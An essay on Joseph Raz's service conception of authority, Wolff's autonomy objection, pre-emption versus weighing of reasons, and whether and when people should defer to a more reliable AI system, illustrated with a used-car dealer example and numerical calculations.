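# Raz's service conception of authority and when it is right to defer to AI

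## What does Raz's service conception of authority say?

The kind of authority that matters to political and legal philosophy is practical authority, the standing to give directives that other people have a duty to follow. Governments claim it over citizens, officers over soldiers, and parents over children. Philosophers distinguish it from epistemic authority, which a source has when its word gives others strong reason to believe something. A weather service has epistemic authority about tomorrow's storm but no standing to order anyone indoors.

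Joseph Raz's service conception is a theory of when practical authority is legitimate. Raz (1939–2022), a philosopher of law and politics, set it out most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Roughly, one party has legitimate authority over another when following its directives helps the other person act on the reasons that already apply to them, unless it is more important that they decide the matter for themselves. Raz had legislators, officials and arbitrators in mind, but the test depends on how following directives affects the follower, so it can also be used to ask whether people should ever do as an AI system directs when it judges some matters better than they do.

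Twenty years after the book, Raz (2006) restated the theory in *The Problem of Authority*, an article in the Minnesota Law Review, as an answer to two problems. The theoretical problem is how somebody's say-so can create a duty. Telling a person that they must do something does not ordinarily give them a duty to do it. If a passer-by tells a homeowner to take down a fence, the homeowner's duties do not change. If the planning office sends the same message, the homeowner may now have a duty to take it down, although all that has changed is that an official wrote a letter. The moral problem is that someone who accepts a duty to obey subjects their will to another's, and it is hard to see how they can do that and still judge for themselves.

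### Wolff's challenge

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that the moral problem had no solution. *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (Wolff, 1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, where obeying means doing something because one is told to. Wolff argued that people, because they can choose and reason about their choices, have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for what they do by finding out the facts, criticising principles, and making the final decision themselves. An autonomous person may learn from others as one mathematician learns from another, by following the proof and seeing that it is valid, but not as a reader learns from an explorer, by taking the explorer's word. Such a person may do what someone else says, but never because that person said so. Wolff concluded that a duty to obey is incompatible with the duty to be autonomous,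 and that philosophical anarchism, the view that no state has a right to its citizens' obedience, seemed the only reasonable political belief.

Wolff's argument is harder to dismiss than its conclusion suggests, because he allowed that people often have good reason to comply. He imagined a sinking ship on which the captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats. A passenger may well decide to obey, since people would die in the confusion otherwise. But the passenger would obey for the same reasons if another passenger had started shouting orders and people were following them. The passenger is responding to the danger of confusion, and the captain's right to command plays no part. More awkwardly for his argument, Wolff agreed that it is sometimes reasonable for patients to follow whatever treatment their doctor prescribes, though they give up their autonomy over that one subject. He even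 wondered whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. If he was right about patients, people sometimes have good reason to follow another person's judgement in place of their own, and Raz's theory is an attempt to say when.

### Directives and exclusionary reasons

A directive is an instruction meant to settle what its subject, the person it is addressed to, is to do. It is supposed to give the subject a different kind of reason than other ways of getting people to act do.

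A threat works by making refusal worse than compliance. In Wolff's example, the victim of a thief with a gun hands over the wallet because the alternative is worse, and recognises the thief's power without supposing that the thief has any right to the money. Wolff remarked that nobody would speak of "cheating" a thief, though people do speak of cheating the tax office. Advice leaves the consequences of refusal unchanged and gives the hearer grounds for a belief about what they have reason to do. In a passage quoted by McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished telling people what they should do from telling them to do it. A request is closer to a directive because it creates a new reason. A friend who asks for a lift to the station gives the driver a new reason to go there, but expects the driver to weigh the request against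 other plans for that afternoon. Someone who issues a directive does not expect this, because the directive is supposed to exclude certain considerations.

To explain how an instruction could do that, Raz distinguished two levels of reasons. First-order reasons are ordinary considerations for or against doing something. Rain, for example, is a reason to take an umbrella, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason not to. People weigh these reasons, and the stronger side prevails. Second-order reasons are reasons to act, or not to act, on other reasons. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on some of the first-order reasons that bear on a choice.

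Raz introduced the idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), and Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, reports that he later called its widespread use "the only novel thesis this book advanced". One of the book's examples, which doesn't involve authority, is about Ann, who hears late one evening of an investment that she must accept or refuse before midnight. She is tired after a difficult day and doesn't trust her judgement, so she turns it down. She has no view on the investment's merits, or none she would rely on. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, but it is a reason for her not to act that night on her own assessment of it.

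According to Raz, directives combine both levels. Moreso's *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* sets out this structure for legal norms, which Raz called protected reasons. A law gives people a first-order reason to behave as it prescribes, and protects that reason with an exclusionary one, a reason not to act on considerations that favour doing otherwise. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to guard a bridge through the night. The soldier now has a reason to stay, and also a reason not to leave because of the cold or a private opinion that the enemy will cross elsewhere. The order does not need to outweigh these considerations, because it excludes considerations of this kind, even if they are weighty and the soldier's opinion is well informed.

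Two limits on this exclusion matter for the dispute with Wolff. First, an exclusionary reason has a limited scope, so an order to guard a bridge may exclude the soldier's discomfort but not reasons against shooting refugees who try to cross. How far the scope extends is contested, and Moreso doubts that Raz settled the question for judges or ordinary citizens. Second, an exclusionary reason restricts how people act but leaves them free to think. Raz pointed out in *The Morality of Freedom* that a person who keeps the law has done everything the law requires, whatever that person thinks of its merits. The soldier can spend the whole night concluding that the order was foolish. Wolff described a person under authority as someone who has stopped deliberating, but Raz's account requires only that the soldier's deliberation not decide what the soldier does.

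### The arbitrator and the three theses

Raz's central example in *The Morality of Freedom* is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision. Suppose they are neighbours who share the cost of a wall and disagree about who should pay for a repair. Each already has reasons on their side, such as who damaged the wall, what they agreed when they built it, and what each can afford. Raz called these dependent reasons. A plainer name is background reasons, meaning the reasons that apply to a person before anyone issues a directive.

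The arbitrator's job is to decide on the basis of those reasons. An arbitrator who ruled for one neighbour because of their nicer garden, or just to finish quickly, would have failed at the task. Raz generalised this into the dependence thesis, according to which authoritative directives should rest on reasons that already apply to their subjects independently and that are relevant to what the subjects are to do. The thesis concerns how authorities ought to decide, and real ones often fall short of it. Directives can satisfy it without furthering the subject's own interests. A soldier's reasons include the defence of other people, so an order that serves those people at the soldier's expense can satisfy the thesis.

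Once the arbitrator has ruled, the neighbours ought to do as the arbitrator said because the arbitrator said so. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz as saying that the decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others", since it is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends. This is the pre-emption thesis. A neighbour who lost cannot weigh the ruling against the old arguments about the damaged wall and conclude that the arguments are stronger. The arbitrator has already weighed those arguments, so weighing them again alongside the ruling would count them twice. It would also make the arbitration pointless, since the neighbours went to an arbitrator because they could not agree on how to weigh them.

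The losing neighbour keeps some grounds for refusing the ruling. Raz allowed that the parties may disregard the decision if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence turns up. These reasons are different in type from those the arbitrator was there to assess, so the ruling does not displace them. Philosophers disagree over whether a directive ever displaces reasons in the way Raz describes. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons.

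It is easy to see why the arbitrator's ruling binds the neighbours, because they agreed to accept the arbitrator. Most people under authority never agreed to anything. For the general case, Raz offered the normal justification thesis, which holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them (other than the directives themselves) by accepting the directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. McBride gives the stock example of a legislator who decides which side of the road people must drive on. Drivers have reasons to avoid collisions whether or not there is a law, and they act on those reasons far more successfully by keeping to the prescribed side than by each working out the best side for every journey.

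The thesis compares deciding alone with following an authority over a run of cases, so it leaves room for mistakes. If someone would choose rightly seven times in ten alone and nine times in ten by following an authority's directives, the authority passes the test even though one directive in ten is wrong. On Raz's view, even a wrong directive can bind its subjects. The word "normal" also matters because, as McBride notes, Raz repeated in 2010 that meeting the thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority. Raz's 2006 article made explicit part of the reason it is not sufficient.

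### The two conditions of 2006

Raz reduced the theory to two conditions and held that one party has legitimate authority over another on matters where both are met.

- **The normal justification condition.** The subject would conform better to reasons that apply to them anyway, meaning reasons other than the authority's directives, by intending to let the directives guide them than by not intending to.
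- **The independence condition.** The matters for which the normal justification condition holds are ones where it is "better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself, unaided by authority".

The independence condition reflects the idea that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly. Parents might choose a better spouse for their adult daughter than she would choose herself, but this would give them no authority over whom she marries. The condition does not specify which matters people should decide for themselves. Raz also held that subjects must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority is legitimate, which is called the knowability condition. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby is certain of three conditions (normal justification, independence and dependence) but finds it difficult to tell whether Raz presupposed reliable belief as a fourth.

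Raz illustrates this with the law that regulates pharmaceutical products. Even without such a law, people would have reasons to avoid medicines that injure them or that do nothing while an illness gets worse. Hardly anyone can act on those reasons unaided, because they can't learn from a packet of pills what they could learn from a clinical trial. Suppose that a regulator employs people who can interpret the trials, and that the law permits the sale of only those drugs that are safe enough for their purpose. A person who intends to follow the law will then take fewer harmful drugs than a person who relies on their own assessment, so the normal justification condition holds. The independence condition seems to hold as well, because although working out for oneself whether a compound damages the liver has some value, few people would think it more important than avoiding the damage.

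Suppose the law's stated purpose is still to protect patients, but the people who write it serve the drug companies, and approvals go to whatever sells. Following the law then no longer helps patients do what they have reason to do. On Raz's account, it loses its legitimate authority over them in this matter, because legitimacy depends on what directives do for the people under them. This is so even if Parliament passed the law by the usual procedure and the penalties for breaking it are unchanged. The law still claims authority, and it may still have power.

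Corruption need not remove authority, because the normal justification condition compares following a directive with deciding for oneself. If a regulator bends a few approvals in industry's favour but still guides most patients better than they would guide themselves, the law keeps its authority. A completely honest regulator with little competence could have no authority. Honest motives matter to the service conception mainly because dishonest ones tend to make directives worse.

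### How an authority can pass the test

The most obvious way for an authority to meet the normal justification condition is to know more than its subjects, as in the drug example. Raz listed several other ways in *The Morality of Freedom*, and an authority may meet the condition in one of them without knowing more than its subjects do.

An authority may have a steadier will. People who know what they ought to do can fail to do it out of bias, temptation or haste, and someone who doesn't face the same pressures can hold them to it. An authority can also help in similar cases, where aiming directly at the right result is self-defeating. A drinker who judges each glass on its merits will find most of them acceptable and end the evening drunk. Following a limit on the number of glasses, possibly one set by someone else, would work better.

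Deciding also takes time and money, and it can cause anxiety and exhaustion. If an authority's decisions are about as good as a person's own would be, that person may do better overall by following them and putting the effort into something else. These savings count in favour of authority only where handing over the decision has no serious drawback.

Finally, an authority may be better placed to bring about something its subjects have reason to bring about but cannot achieve separately. In the traffic law example, the legislator doesn't know whether driving on the left or the right is better, and perhaps neither is. But drivers need everyone to pick the same side, and a legislator whom they all recognise can get them to do so. Raz noted that an authority has this advantage only if people acknowledge its authority. Unlike an expert on drug safety, whose knowledge doesn't depend on having followers,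 a legislator cannot coordinate drivers without them.

### Why authority comes in pieces

Both conditions compare a particular subject's prospects on a particular matter, so on Raz's account a government can have authority over some citizens but not others, and over the same citizen on some questions but not others. For example, Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority over drug safety, and that a villager who has lived beside a river all their life may not be subject to the government's authority over navigation and conservation there. Each of them already knows the relevant facts, perhaps better than the person who drafted the regulations.

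The pharmacologist's exemption is narrow. The pharmacologist has no special knowledge of rivers and needs a common rule of the road as much as anyone else. Even on the subject of drugs, the expertise covers only what is safe to take. It gives no advantage in deciding how pharmacies should keep records so that a contaminated batch can be traced, which is a matter of coordination. Where the government has no authority over the pharmacologist, there may still be reasons to comply, such as to avoid setting a bad example, through open defiance, for people who do need the rule. Like the reasons of Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship, these can be strong without amounting to a duty to obey.

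Legal systems do not vary their claims to authority from person to person. A drug law applies to the pharmacologist and the layperson in the same words and requires the same obedience from both. Raz concluded that states generally claim more authority than they have. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, accordingly classes him as a moderate anarchist, one who doubts that any general obligation to obey the law extends as far as the law itself. Wolff, by contrast, argued a priori that the very idea of legitimate authority conflicts with autonomy, so no possible state could have it. To refute him, Raz needs only to show that authority can be legitimate over some people on some matters, and the well-run drug regulator is meant to be an example.

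Whether the service conception reconciles authority with autonomy depends on why judging for oneself matters. Raz argued that people value the ability to guide themselves by their own judgement chiefly because it lets them conform to reason, and that they still use this ability when they judge that another party will guide them better on some matter. A patient who picks a competent doctor and follows the prescription, for example, has exercised judgement about the doctor. Gur observes that Raz accepts the moral importance Wolff gave to autonomy and disputes only the claim that authority is incompatible with it.

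Gur, however, doubts that the conflict between authority and autonomy disappears. He argues that even if the service conception is correct, it works by balancing one aspect of a person's autonomy against another, so that one gives way. That seems right, and the independence condition is evidence for it. If following a better judge did not reduce a person's autonomy at all, the condition would not need to exempt matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A patient who follows a doctor's prescription gets closer to what they have reason to want, and they chose whom to trust, but the doctor decided on the treatment.

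## Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own reasoning or be weighed with it?

Raz's account of authority depends on pre-emption, the idea that a better judge's verdict should replace people's own reasons. If people could do as well by weighing the verdict with those reasons, a directive would be no more than weighty advice. Raz had two arguments against weighing them together, and both apply to any judge who is more reliable than the person deciding, whether an official or an AI system.

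### Double counting and lost advantage

One argument from the arbitrator example is that weighing a verdict alongside the reasons behind it counts those reasons twice. Suppose a surveyor values a house at £200,000 after allowing for damp in the cellar. A buyer who takes off another £10,000 because of the damp has deducted for it twice.

This argument applies only to the reasons the surveyor took into account. It gives the buyer no reason to ignore a crack behind a wardrobe that the surveyor never moved. The buyer can also avoid double counting by asking what the surveyor has already allowed for, leaving that out, and weighing the verdict with whatever remains. Double counting is a mistake in weighing, and it would take another argument to show that people shouldn't weigh at all.

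Raz's other argument is about accuracy. Rocchè (2026), in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, quotes him as holding that if people could challenge a directive whenever it was mistaken, they would lose the advantage of a more reliable guide. People can only challenge the directives that seem mistaken to them, and by assumption they judge such matters worse than the authority does.

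Raz also considered a compromise, in a passage that Quigley (2023) quotes in *Against Deference to Authority*. A person could treat the authority's reasons as "20 percent stronger than it would otherwise appear to me" and act on the adjusted total. Raz thought this would fail too. When the extra weight brings the person round to the authority's view, they make mistakes only as often as the authority does. When they still disagree, they make mistakes as often as they did before, which is more often than the authority, so they would do better to defer in those cases as well. Raz assumed that the person has no other relevant information, and much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

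### The argument in numbers

Suppose a used-car dealer must predict whether each car on offer will need a major repair within a year. Suppose also that the dealer is right for 60% of the cars, that an AI system working from photographs and service records is right for 90%, and that their errors are independent, so the dealer is equally accurate on the cars the AI gets wrong and on the rest.

Out of 100 cars, the AI and the dealer will both be right about 54, the AI alone about 36, the dealer alone about 6, and neither about 4. They disagree about 42 cars, and since each question has only two answers, one of them must be right. The AI is right about 36 of the 42, or 86%. A dealer who always sides with the AI will be right about 90 cars, compared with 60 for a dealer who always sticks with their own judgment.

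Independence matters less here than it might seem. The AI is wrong about only 10 cars in 100, so the dealer can be right in at most 10 of their disagreements. Even if the dealer is right in all 10, the AI would be right in the other 40, or 80% of their disagreements.

The same figures show the flaw in Raz's compromise. Suppose the dealer sides with the AI except on cars they feel especially sure about. If they feel sure as often when they are wrong as when they are right, the AI will be right in 86% of the cases where they overrule it.

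But the dealer may know something that the AI doesn't. Suppose that one car in ten has an engine that knocks, which the dealer can hear and which doesn't show in photographs or records. The AI is right about only 40% of these cars, because their paperwork is reassuring, and the dealer is right about 80%. If the overall figures stay the same, 1,000 cars divide up like this:

| | Cars | AI right | Dealer right |
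|---|---|---|---|
| Engine knocks | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| All other cars | 900 | 860 | 520 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |

A dealer who overrides the AI on the knocking cars and follows it on the others will judge 80 knocking cars and 860 others correctly, so accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. This holds whether or not their errors are independent, since it depends only on how often the dealer and the AI are each right in each group.

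The gain depends on how well the dealer can tell a knock from a harmless rattle. Each time the dealer mistakes an ordinary car for a knocking one, they lose an average of 0.38 correct answers, because the AI is right about 96% of the ordinary cars and the dealer about 58%. Misclassifying about 106 of the 900 ordinary cars, or roughly 12%, cancels out the 40 extra correct answers, so the dealer does no better than if they had never overridden the AI. At that point, slightly more than half of the dealer's overrides are false alarms.

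This calculation assumes that the dealer hears every real knock, that the misclassified cars are no harder or easier than other ordinary cars, and that both kinds of wrong answer are equally bad. If the dealer heard only half of the knocks, the gain would fall to two points and the break-even rate to about 6%. A later section covers the evidence on how well people pick out an AI's errors. The example shows that Raz's argument is sound if the dealer's confidence is unrelated to who is right, but fails if the dealer has a good enough signal.

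### Exceptions that cannot be listed in advance

Raz could accept all of this. In the passage that Quigley quotes, he allowed that a person may have information showing that an authority is better in some areas but not in others, and that it may then lack authority in the others. The dealer would then be in the pharmacologist's position, and the AI would have authority over the dealer about ordinary cars but not about cars that knock.

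Quigley argues that this answer works only when people can identify the exceptions beforehand, and often they can't. Someone with no expertise in a field may happen to know something relevant about a single case, which he calls accidental expertise. In one example, a government responds to a pandemic with a reasonable policy of dividing the country into districts and restricting travel between them. One citizen lives beside a boundary, and a relative who is ill and not getting proper care lives a few streets away on the other side. The citizen has no special knowledge of epidemics but knows where the two houses are and that the boundary had to be drawn somewhere.

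Quigley also gives the example of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in early 2020 advised most people against wearing face masks while wanting to keep them for medical staff. He thinks non-experts could see that this was inconsistent and that a worry about supplies better explained the advice. He cites a March 2020 article by Zeynep Tufekci, an academic without medical credentials, that made this argument about a month before the agency changed its position. In his view, a person with a weak immune system would have done better to work the matter out alone at that stage, even though the agency knew far more about disease.

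Raz provided for some errors by distinguishing clear mistakes from significant ones and allowing that people can recognise a clear mistake without going through the reasoning again. If every item on a bill is positive and the total is negative, a customer can see that the total is wrong without adding anything up. Quigley accepts this, and he accepts that some errors are so well hidden that people do best to obey. His objection concerns the cases in between, which he calls suspicious, where something seems wrong but it takes thought to find out whether it is. To decide whether the authority binds them in such a case, people have to look at the merits of the particular directive, and exclusionary reasons were supposed to keep them from acting on those merits.

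In 2006 Raz remarked that people inquire further when the issue is important, including when they are establishing whether an authority exists. Quigley replies that if this inquiry covers only the authority's general record, it won't catch a rare error by a reliable authority. If it covers the directive itself, the directive doesn't exclude any reasons from consideration in the cases that matter most.

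Quigley proposes that people should treat obedience as a habit. He defines a habit as an automatic disposition that can be trained and that gives way when something unusual happens. Most commuters, for example, don't think about their route until they hear that a road has closed. He justifies habits by Raz's own test, since a good habit leads people to conform to their reasons better than the alternatives would. Keeping up a good habit is also a limited reason to obey a directive that isn't very good.

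The dealer who follows the AI until an engine knocks has a habit of this kind, and it beats strict replacement as long as false alarms are rare enough. Quigley's account does less well after the knock. He says that once something interrupts the habit, the person deliberates with no reasons excluded, so the dealer would again consider opinions about paintwork and mileage that were right only 60% of the time. As a safeguard, Quigley suggests disobeying only when one's confidence is well above half, perhaps above 0.75. But that threshold is too low if the dealer reaches it before taking the AI's answer into account, because the AI is right 90% of the time. Quigley also says that people should defer if they find they know too little to get anywhere. A dealer who overrides the AI because of the knock but keeps ignoring their own views on paintwork would probably do better than one who reconsiders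 everything, and would still be excluding some reasons in the way Raz described.

### Following a rule one knows to be imperfect

Rocchè groups Raz's theory with others that he calls indirect theories of decision-making. These theories set a goal but advise people to follow some other standard, because doing so will bring them closer to the goal than aiming at it directly. His main comparison is with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit discussed consequentialism, the view that people ought to bring about the best outcome, and argued that outcomes might be worse if everyone were always trying to do so. In one of his cases, a mother can give a benefit to her child or a larger one to a stranger. Consequentialism implies that she acts wrongly if she favours her child. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing, because it would be worse overall if she lost the love that leads her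 to do it.

Rocchè finds the same structure in Raz. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and the van is of no military use. On Raz's account, the van's uselessness is still a good reason against taking it, but the soldier should not act on that reason. This explains why people may want both to decorate and to court-martial a soldier who disobeys a legitimate officer's bad order. The drawback of pre-emption is that a person who follows even an excellent authority will sometimes do what they think is wrong, and will sometimes be correct in thinking so.

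Rocchè argues that this drawback is harder to accept in Raz's case than in Parfit's. An indirect consequentialist can replace an unnatural way of deciding with a natural one, such as loving one's children and keeping one's promises, and people who decide that way may never need to know that a theory lies behind it. Raz's subjects give up the natural way of deciding, which is to judge the case themselves, for an unnatural one, and they know that the rule they follow is imperfect. Rocchè offers this as a theoretical explanation of why people find rule-following mentally demanding, and says he has no empirical support for it. It fits the case of the dealer, who has to follow an AI that will be wrong about one car in ten, even while looking at a car that seems sound.

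Rocchè also raises a harder question for Raz. If the goal is to conform to the background reasons, people should use whatever way of deciding best achieves that. It isn't obvious why they should instead choose a method because it keeps excluded reasons out of their motives. Quigley's habit and excluding reasons are both candidates for the best method, and excluding reasons deserves preference only if it gives better results.

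### Whether weighing could do the same work

Himma argues that excluding reasons never achieves anything that weighing them can't. Jeremy, the soldier with the van in Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms*, says that orders are orders whatever the merits. Himma replies that Jeremy could reach the same decision by treating the order as a very weighty ordinary reason, one that only something like gross injustice would outweigh. He makes the same argument about Ann, who was too tired to judge an investment. Considering an offer is itself an act, he says, and Ann's tiredness is an ordinary reason not to do it that night.

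Raz's remaining example is Colin, who has promised himself to disregard his own interests when deciding about his son's education. Paying for the school he has in mind would mean keeping his job instead of writing the book he wants to write. Raz thought the promise gives Colin a reason not to act on his wish to write. Himma thinks the promise is simply a strong reason on one side. He concludes that Raz's examples show that the idea of an exclusionary reason is coherent, but not that rational people ever need it. He adds that philosophers hadn't heard of such reasons before Raz described them, which would be odd if ordinary reasoning relied on them.

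Himma seems right that, for any single decision, someone could assign weights that give the same result as exclusion. But the accuracy argument is about people who are bad at assigning weights. Suppose the dealer accepts that the AI has the better record but still feels 95% sure about nearly every car. If they weigh that 95% against the AI's 90%, they will side with themselves in nearly every disagreement and be right about 60% of cars. To benefit from replacement, the dealer only has to compare the AI's record with their own correctly, whereas to benefit from weighing, they must judge correctly how much weight their own opinion deserves on each car.

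This defence of exclusion creates a problem for Raz because it makes excluding reasons a useful technique for people who weigh badly, whereas he had claimed that exclusion was essential to what a mandatory norm is. Someone who knew exactly how reliable they were on each car could weigh everything and do no worse than if they excluded their own reasons.

### Pre-emption of belief

People often ask AI systems questions of fact, where the issue is what to believe rather than what to do. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). McMyler (2014) sets out her view in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*. If someone conscientiously trusts another person's way of forming beliefs on a subject more than their own, that person's belief gives them a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces their own reasons. In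 Zagzebski's example, someone who isn't sure where a lecture is follows a group of people who are going to it, and takes their belief about the room as authoritative. She also applied the account to thermometers and satellite navigation, so it needs no change to cover AI systems. Raz himself wrote that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

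McMyler doubts that, in Raz's terms, a better judge's verdict can replace one's own reasoning about what to believe. Exclusionary reasons are reasons not to act for certain other reasons, and refraining from acting for a reason is itself something people can do. He finds no parallel in belief, because evidence bears on whether something is true, and "whether to believe it for this reason" is a different question. He tentatively concludes that there can be no pre-emptive reasons for belief, if these are meant to be second-order reasons of Raz's kind.

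One response is that a better judge's verdict changes what a person's own evidence is worth. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann among the defenders of pre-emption. They explain pre-emption as a form of defeat, in which new information takes away the support that some evidence seemed to give. The verdict of an epistemic authority gives people reason to distrust their own assessment of the subject as a source of evidence. This account keeps Zagzebski's conclusion that one's own reasons drop out, but reaches it by ordinary rules of evidence. It also avoids McMyler's objection, because information about how reliable a source is bears on what is true.

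Supporters of the total evidence view, among them Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger, hold that people should give an authority's verdict a lot of weight but combine it with their other evidence. Lange reports several of their objections to pre-emption. An authority can overlook something a layperson knows. Lackey argues that people who have let an authority replace their own reasons may be unable to reassess that authority if it turns out to be corrupt or irrational. Jäger and others object that people who stop basing a belief on their own grounds and rely only on someone's word may end up understanding less than before.

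The dealer's figures support the total evidence view on one point. The AI's answer is right 93% of the time when the dealer agrees with it and 86% of the time when they disagree, because the dealer's own opinion, which is right 60% of the time, provides some evidence, though weak. A dealer who lets the AI's verdict replace everything else will be 90% confident in both situations, and so will be slightly underconfident when they agree and slightly overconfident when they disagree.

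This assumes, however, that the dealer's opinions are independent of the AI's answer. If they come from the same photographs and records that the AI used, their agreement adds much less, because the AI's answer already reflects most of that evidence. Raz's double-counting argument is strongest in this situation. How far people should set aside their own reasons therefore depends on how much those reasons overlap with the judge's.

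### Lange's argument about AI

Lange applies this debate to AI systems that are reliably better than people in some field. He calls the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons AI preemptionism, and argues that the standard objections to pre-emption are stronger against it. Users may assume that a system has already taken their reasons into account, because it performs well and they can't see how it reaches its answers. Algorithms can also shape what people see and believe without their noticing, which strengthens Lackey's worry about corrupt authorities. A doctor who replaces their own diagnosis with an unexplained output has no medical grounds for the new one.

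He therefore proposes a total evidence view, on which an AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. His detailed rule is that users should withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

- The question falls outside the field in which the AI has been validated.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human expert or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
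- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In every other situation, the rule is that the user defers.

Lange's rule is much closer to pre-emption than his contrast between replacing and weighing suggests, because it replaces the user's reasoning by default and lists exceptions. Suppose the AI is working within its field, nobody of similar reliability disagrees, and a user has considered the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. None of the four exceptions applies, so the user should adopt the AI's answer, and their own reasoning has no effect on the result. Raz would have said the same about the neighbours and the arbitrator, and he allowed a similar list of exceptions.

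His objections are not equally strong. Pre-emption requires people to think that an authority does better than they do, not that it is infallible, so the worry about apparent infallibility is about people who misapply the idea. Lackey's worry is more serious, because people need some judgement of their own to notice that an authority has gone wrong. But they can keep forming their own judgements without acting on them. If the dealer does this while following the AI, they should expect to disagree with it about 42% of the time. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, they would disagree 48% of the time. The dealer could notice that change over a thousand cars, but almost certainly not over fifty.

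The exception for reasons that the AI did not consider is the hardest to apply because, as Lange stresses, users who can't see how a system reached its answer often can't tell whether it took their reason into account. They risk counting the reason twice if they weigh it and leaving it out if they don't. Lange suggests that a user might give the AI the missing reason and ask for an updated assessment. The dealer, for example, could report the knock and see whether the prediction changes. This avoids double counting if the AI handles the new information well, but the dealer then relies on the AI to weigh the one thing that they were better at judging.

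### When the AI is far better

Weighing makes less difference as the gap in reliability widens. Even when the AI is 90% reliable and the dealer 60%, a dealer who weighed both opinions correctly would never change the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question because of an ordinary hunch, since an independent opinion would have to be more than 90% reliable on that car to change the answer. But weighing does change the dealer's confidence, which can affect decisions. Suppose the dealer will guarantee a car for a year only if there is at least a 92% chance that it is sound, and that the AI and the dealer are each as reliable when they call a car sound as when they call it faulty. A dealer who replaces their opinion with the AI's will be 90% sure about each car the AI calls sound and will never offer a guarantee. One who weighs both opinions can offer it whenever both call the car sound.

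Now suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and the dealer still 60%. The AI's answer is right 99.3% of the time when they agree and 98.5% when they disagree. A difference of less than one percentage point changes very few decisions, so weighing the dealer's opinion almost always leads to the same choice as ignoring it.

A more accurate AI also leaves less room for useful exceptions. If it is wrong about only 10 cars in 1,000, a group in which it is right only 40% of the time can contain at most about 17 cars. If the dealer is right about 80% of that group, overriding the AI there gains about 7 correct answers. Wrongly including about 17 of the other 983 cars in the group would cancel that gain. That is a false alarm rate of 1.7%, compared with 12% for the weaker AI. A dealer whose ear for engines improved on the weaker AI could easily make the stronger one's results worse.

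Some information stays useful however good the AI becomes. If the dealer notices that the photographs show a different car, the AI's answer is no guide to the car on the forecourt. The dealer can know this without being a better judge of cars than the AI.

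## Can an AI's instructions bind people, or only advise them?

Practical authority is the power to impose duties on people, as a commander does by ordering a soldier not to abandon a bridge. An AI's greater accuracy doesn't show that it has this power. A used-car dealer who ignores a more accurate AI system and buys a car with a failing gearbox has wasted their own money but hasn't broken a duty. The dealer might have excellent reason to let the AI's verdict replace their own judgement without owing it obedience.

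### What could have authority at all

In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), Raz argued that every legal system claims legitimate authority over the people it governs. Many of these claims are false, but Raz thought that law must be the kind of thing that could have authority, or the claim would make no sense. A tree could not have authority because it cannot communicate with anyone, but a government that lacks authority because its ministers are incompetent could gain it by appointing better ones.

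Raz added two requirements, which he drew from authorities' role in mediating between people and their reasons. A directive must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of how its subjects ought to behave. Its subjects must also be able to identify it without relying on the considerations it was supposed to settle. Suppose the parties to a dispute learn only that the arbitrator has reached the one fair decision. Even if this is true, it is useless to them, because they would have to work out for themselves what is fair to find out what the decision is.

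These requirements only pick out candidates for authority. A tyrant meets them all.

A navigation app's "turn left in 200 metres" is as easy to identify as any road sign, because the driver needs no opinion about routes to know what the instruction is. A chatbot's instructions can be harder to identify. If it tells a tenant to treat the landlord fairly over the deposit, the tenant still has to work out what is fair, which isn't a problem with an instruction to give two months' written notice by Friday. If a chatbot revises its answer whenever the user objects, the user's own arguments also help determine what the instruction is, as if the arbitrator reopened the case each time the losing neighbour complained.

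An autonomous agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often gives no one instructions. An agent that books a flight for its user has not told the user to do anything. But some agents assign work to people. For example, an agent that schedules repairs for a heating company might tell each technician by message which boiler to fix next. The message is easy to identify, and it leaves no room for the technician's views on the best order of visits.

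It is harder to assess whether an AI's output meets the requirement of a view. A navigation app compares journey times, which is hardly a view about how drivers ought to behave, although its makers presumably think that drivers who want to arrive soon will do well to use it. A chatbot replies in the first person and recommends things, so its output at least has the form of a view. If presentation is enough, that output fits Raz's wording whether or not the chatbot has a mind. In 2006, however, Raz observed that directives come from agents who are set on determining what we ought to do, and he described the whole problem of authority as one of subjecting one's will to another's. *The Nature of Authority*, a volume in a Cambridge series on jurisprudence, states more explicitly that only personal, rationally competent beings issue authoritative instructions.

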